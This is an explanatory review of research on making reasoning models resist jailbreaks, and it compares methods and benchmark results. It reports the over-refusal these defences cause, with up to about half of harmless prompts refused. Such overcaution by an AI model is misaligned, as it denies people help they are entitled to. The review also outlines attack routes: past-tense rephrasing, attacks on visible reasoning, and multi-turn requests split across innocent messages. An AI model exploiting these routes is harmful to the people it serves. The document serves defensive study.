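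Comparing o1 with GPT-4o cannot show which part of o1's training was responsible for the result, because the models differ in ability as well as in safety training. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), reinforcement learning also taught o1 to perform complex reasoning in general. The attacks were also old. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed them against models that do not deliberate, and he expects new attacks aimed at o1's chain of thought.

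Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense jailbroke even the o1 models, which often flagged a possible harm but then allowed the request as historical. A model that has learned a rule can evidently still misapply it to an unusual case.

### More reasoning with the same weights

The effect of reasoning time is easy to isolate, because a tester can let a finished model reason for longer without changing its data or objective. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. Across a variety of attacks, more computation made the models more robust, and in many cases the attacks' success rate tended towards zero. The paper also reports settings where more computation didn't help, and new attacks directed at the reasoning itself.

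Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could see the chain of thought, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. A longer chain is more likely to reveal harmful content if each token carries some risk of doing so. With a hypothetical risk of one in 10,000 per token, a chain of 1,000 tokens would reveal harmful content about 10% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time.

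The benefit of extra computation also seems to depend on the training data. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. In its experiments, simple ways of adding computation greatly improved robustness, but only in models that were already robust enough, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. The paper recommends training on attacked data to get more out of each unit of computation. On this account, reasoning extends the coverage that a model already has, so a developer who uses too little data will gain less from it.

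### Reasoning copied from another model

Changing the reasoning text while keeping the loss fixed tests the effect of the data. Nguyen and colleagues came close to this test when they added reasoning traces to Llama's SFT data. The traces helped a great deal on their StrongREJECT prompts but very little on WildJailbreak.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) varied which model wrote the reasoning. They used seven open reasoning models to teach six smaller student models on a public set of about 41,000 prompts. Larger teachers gave safer responses to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. A weak teacher could also sharply reduce a student's general ability. The most capable student, with 14 billion parameters, lost 48% to 57% of its performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

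Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a student had failed, more than half of its responses were safe. A developer who can choose among responses could pick a safe one, but an attacker who can choose needs only one unsafe response. A model that responds safely 60% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in eight independent tries.

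To pick the safest response, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's internal activations with those of the same model before the reasoning training, and chose the response for which the two differed most. This lowered the ASR by 28% to 35% relative to its previous level on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% when they repeated the test after reinforcement learning. Choosing at random made almost no difference, so sampling more responses is not enough by itself. Choosing the response the model was most certain about raised the ASR by 46% to 87%. The method also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, a drawback that Pathmanathan and Huang play down.

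They conclude that the unsafe responses come from the base model and survive both stages of training. This would fit a KL term pulling the model toward its reference model, although the supervised stage has no such term. However, the original model would probably have complied with most of these prompts, so harmful answers were bound to resemble its behaviour more than refusals did, whatever caused the failure.

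### What a reward for reasoning adds

In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to improve the reinforcement stage. They started from reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model, and first fine-tuned each one on 100 examples of safety reasoning followed by a refusal. A judge model, GPT-4o, then gave four rewards for each response to a harmful prompt: for assessing the danger in the reasoning, for keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, for making them agree, and for offering useful safe advice. The total is

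$$R=R_{\text{assess}}+R_{\text{harmless}}+R_{\text{agree}}+R_{\text{useful}}$$

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If the model already handles a prompt well every time, the rewards barely differ and it learns little, so Sun and colleagues left out the easiest prompts and favoured those of medium difficulty. Training did not converge when they chose prompts at random.

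These are results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Safe reasoning" is the score for the chain of thought on a separate benchmark, and the last column averages tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | PAIR ASR | Safe reasoning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 51.4% | 24.6% | 65.5% |
| Warm-up on 100 examples | 36.0% | 43.5% | 30.5% | 63.9% |
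| STAR-1, imitation only | 10.4% | 1.6% | 45.4% | 61.5% |
| RealSafe-R1, imitation only | 1.8% | 10.1% | 54.9% | – |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 0.8% | 5.4% | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| SAVeR² | 1.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 64.8% |

The table doesn't cleanly compare imitation with reward. In the first, second and last rows, reinforcement learning seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in vulnerability, but the warm-up was a single pass over 100 examples with a batch size of 128, which amounts to one gradient step. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 also removed most of the vulnerability by imitating reasoning text, with no reward, but they used different data from SAVeR².

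The model trained using GRPO with one reward had an attack success rate on WildJailbreak as low as SAVeR²'s, although its reasoning was hardly safer than the untrained model's. A model can apparently learn to resist these attacks without learning to reason safely about them.

Sun and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time, which is closer to a test of the objective. Without the harmlessness reward, the WildJailbreak ASR was 33.6%, nearly as high as after the warm-up. It was 10.4% without the reward for assessing danger and 6.8% without the agreement reward. So the reward matters a great deal, but mostly the part that penalises harmful content. Some of the information in the reward also comes from text, because a language model wrote guidelines for each training prompt, including a list of the harmful content to look for.

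They also tested a direct conflict between goals. At each step they computed a gradient $g_s$ for safety and a gradient $g_r$ for ordinary reasoning tasks. When the two pointed in opposing directions, they removed the opposing part from the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_s=(2,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(2,0)$, which no longer works against reasoning. Leaving out this correction lowered the score on a mathematics test from 93.1% to 90.6% and raised the WildJailbreak ASR from 1.6% to 2.8%, a difference of three prompts in 250. So the conflict was real, but removing it did little for jailbreak resistance. It was also a conflict with mathematics and coding, whereas Wei and colleagues had in mind a conflict with following instructions.

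Over-refusal complicates the headline results. The version of SAVeR² in the table refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on average across three benchmarks, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts that look dangerous and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering. Over-refusal fell to 22.3%, but the WildJailbreak ASR rose to 4.4%.

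Finally, Sun and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and original models at each token, as Qi and colleagues had done. It stayed high throughout responses to harmful prompts and low on general tasks, which they take as a sign of deep alignment. Qi's group measured it on harmful answers, to see whether the trained model would still refuse partway through one. Sun and colleagues do not state what generated their responses. If the trained model generated them, the high divergence shows that it reasons differently from the start, but not whether it could stop a harmful answer that an attacker had begun.

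### A decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) has the model give its assessment and a label, comply or refuse, before every reply. It targets multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

The simpler of its two rewards needs no judge because the researchers built the training conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless. A response earns 1 if its final label matches the known one and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could score well on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping.

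They trained rival methods on the same conversations. The ASRs are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Over-refusal | Qwen3 8B: ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.1% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 7.2% |
| SFT | 24.1% | 14.0% | 40.1% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 30.6% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.0% |
| Assessment format, no training | 33.7% | 8.0% | 28.2% | 14.8% |
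| Assessment format and label reward | 9.6% | 20.4% | 6.6% | 26.4% |

The best competing methods reached 13.7% on Llama and 14.3% on Qwen. Average scores on six general tests changed by half a point or less after the label training. The drawback was larger on a second over-refusal benchmark, where refusals of harmless requests rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen.

The fourth row shows the effect of the format without the training. Asking an untrained model to assess each request accounts for 6.4 of the 30.5 points of improvement on Llama and 25.7 of the 47.3 points on Qwen. These gains may come from the reminder about harm in the instructions as much as from the extra computation. Training accounts for the remaining 24.1 points on Llama and 21.6 on Qwen.

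Training probably changed the models' decision whether to refuse. When the researchers forced the label to "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training, so the models could already act on a decision to refuse and had to learn when to make it. The experiment doesn't show whether they needed reinforcement learning for that, because the SFT baseline imitated safe replies without assessments and so differed from the full method in both the training text and the loss. Fine-tuning on correct assessments and labels would have separated the two effects.

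The results also depend on how familiar the attack is. On new harmful requests delivered through the kinds of attack used in training, the trained Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) was 1.2%. On MHJ, one of three benchmarks absent from training, it was 41.5%. For Qwen, the rates were 2.9% and 24.8%. The untrained Llama model's ASR on MHJ was 62.0%, so training the model to write an assessment first still helped on unfamiliar attacks.

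### The model and its filters

Tests of commercial models raise a further difficulty, because a company may put separate filters around the model. If the model gives a harmful answer to a share $a$ of attacks, and the filters miss a share $m$ of those answers, the tester sees

$$\text{ASR}=a\times m$$

A model with $a=20\%$ behind a filter with $m=5\%$ has an ASR of 1%, as does a model with $a=2\%$ behind a filter with $m=50\%$. The two systems are equally safe against these attacks, but the second model itself fails to refuse only a tenth as often, and only $a$ depends on the model's safety data and objective. A filter can have a large effect, as did the classifier that Zou and colleagues attached to an unmodified Llama 3 8B.

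Sun and colleagues compared their largest model, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, with commercial models from 2025. On a benchmark of risky requests, it gave safe answers 98.8% of the time, against 99.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 95.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.6% for the original R1. Its reasoning was safe 73.0% of the time, against 48.9% for Claude and 40.5% for Gemini. These figures do not measure jailbreak resistance, and the commercial models' scores may also reflect filters around the models. To attribute resistance to training, a tester would have to run the same attacks with any filters switched off.
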